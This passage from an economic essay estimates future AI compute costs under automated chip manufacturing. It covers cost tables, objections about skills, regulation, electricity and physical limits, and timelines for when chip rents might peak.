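Equipment and buildings cost much more than energy today. On the figures used earlier, a B200 sold at no profit to Nvidia would cost its owner $2.27 an hour. The B200's rated speed is 2.25 times the H100's, so the same computation as one H100-hour would cost about $1.01.

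| | Equipment and buildings | Power and other running costs | Total for an H100-hour of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 with no profit for Nvidia | $0.89 | $0.12 | $1.01 |
| Equipment and buildings 90% cheaper | $0.09 | $0.12 | $0.21 |
| The same, after five more years of gains in energy efficiency | $0.09 | $0.03 | $0.12 |

A 90% fall in the cost of equipment and buildings is a reasonable assumption for full automation. Davidson and Hadshar put labour at very roughly half the cost of producing machinery and buildings, so nearly free labour would roughly halve that cost. If costs then fell by 30% with each doubling of output, as they have for chips, the total fall would reach 90% after four or five doublings. Raw materials probably wouldn't prevent this, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy.

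The last row is based on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that leading systems' computation per watt has grown 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, it grows 4.3-fold in five years. In the last row, all running costs fall by the same factor, though some, such as repairs, might fall more slowly.

Prices would stay above this floor while the economy was growing very fast. The table assumes investors accept a return of 10% a year. If they could double their money in about a year by building robots, they would want a similar return from chips. At 70% a year, the 9 cents for equipment and buildings becomes about 25 cents, and the total in the second row rises from 21 to 37 cents.

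### Objections

Much of what chip engineers know is tacit, meaning they learned it through practice and never wrote it down. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that specialists pass this knowledge from master to apprentice, and that few of these specialists work at AI labs, so it's hard to collect as training data. AI could learn some of it by watching. Davidson and Hadshar imagine AI advising workers who wear cameras and microphones, and these devices would also record how they work. But TSMC and ASML have good reason to keep their methods from outsiders, so AI may learn chipmaking only as quickly as these companies allow.

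The supply chain also includes thousands of firms, and a shortage of one part can stop a machine from shipping. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI will automate the quick steps first and then help shorten the slow ones. Binder argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks matter less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could all move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This argument fits construction better than chip toolmaking. A former warehouse worker can't quickly learn to polish mirrors for an EUV machine, so output might grow very little until AI could do that job too.

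*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) likewise identifies skilled people as the main limit. It concludes that expanding factories alone is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034. That ceiling is too high to be much help in predicting prices. An H100 running all year does about 3 × 10^22 operations, so 10^36 would take around 30 trillion H100-years. To reach that total by 2034, the world's stock of AI chips would have to grow about fivefold every year from the end of 2025.

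Permits and other rules could delay construction for years. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the sceptics' view that factory construction times and regulation would spread the feedback between AI and industry over decades. Binder thinks rules would only move the boom elsewhere, because any state or country that allowed robots would become much richer than its neighbours. In Forethought's podcast *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. The argument that the boom would move elsewhere is weaker for advanced chips, because a country that allows robots could still lack EUV machines, which only ASML makes and whose export governments can restrict.

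Electricity may be the hardest limit to overcome. A 2026 forecast for the Europe 2031 scenario, which builds on AI 2027, puts the power of the world's AI data centres at about 370 gigawatts in 2031. If computation then quadrupled every year and energy efficiency kept improving at its recent rate, power use would triple each year, passing 1,100 gigawatts after one year and 3,300 after two, which is about the world's average electricity use today. Even in Binder's automated economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. If shortages made electricity five times as expensive, powering an H100 would cost about 50 cents an hour instead of 10.

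Physical limits are much further off. Davidson and colleagues estimate that current chip technology could become about 100 times more efficient, which would take 16 years at the recent rate. Their millionfold figure assumes that chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This limit is k · T · ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is temperature, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. A reader of the forum essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that heat would cause too many errors near that limit, and that a practical chip would need at least 100 · k · T per bit. That is about 144 times the minimum, and would reduce a millionfold gain to about 7,000-fold.

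The Earth can also get rid of only so much heat, which limits how much compute it can support. GATE caps the world's usable compute at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, assuming the most efficient chips possible with today's type of transistor and an energy budget of 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. That is roughly 300 million times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do. Davidson and colleagues suggest that solar power in space could eventually allow another billionfold expansion in chip production, but they give no costs for it.

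### Dates and delays

Forecasts of very capable AI around 2030 don't necessarily include a simultaneous surge in chip supply. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments intervene. But the same group's *AI 2027* projected that after 2027, wafer shortages would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year, and the Europe 2031 forecast has growth in AI compute slowing to the same rate by 2031.

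| Source | Date or delay |
|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Months for better chip technology to take effect, years for new factories |
| Davidson and Hadshar | About a year for robots to double at first, or possibly a few years |
| Binder | Under two years for a fully automated economy to double |
| *GATE* | 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production for a chip factory |
| Denain and Rivière | About three years from a surge in demand to millions of humanoids a year |
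| AI 2027 | Automated chip design in 2027, with little effect on supply that year |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence in 2030 without government action |
| Sceptics described in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* | Decades |

Suppose AI and robots can do all the necessary work in 2030. Chipmakers might then need a year to get enough robots and another three to four years to build the tools and factories, so the first robot-built factories would open in roughly 2034 or 2035. If capacity then doubled three times before its growth rate doubled, as in the price example, rents would peak in 2037 or 2038 and return to their starting level about two years later. The peak would come in 2035 or 2036 with one doubling instead of three, and around 2040 with five.

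Rents could fall sooner if a burst of software progress let AI find much faster ways to build factories. Davidson and colleagues consider this one of three fairly plausible scenarios. In another, AI progress stays near its 2020 to 2024 pace at first, because chips and factories take so long to make, and then speeds up.

A different approach is to extend the historical trend without asking how manufacturers would achieve it. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that computing costs have been falling at an accelerating rate for over a century, which would make computation about 1,000 times cheaper between 2023 and 2030. The evidence so far is against this. Epoch AI has found that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and if that rate continues, computation will become about 16 times cheaper over those seven years.

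The starting date matters more than any of the delays. Binder points out that nobody knows whether AI that can do people's work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If it arrives in 2050, rents would peak in the late 2050s on the same schedule.
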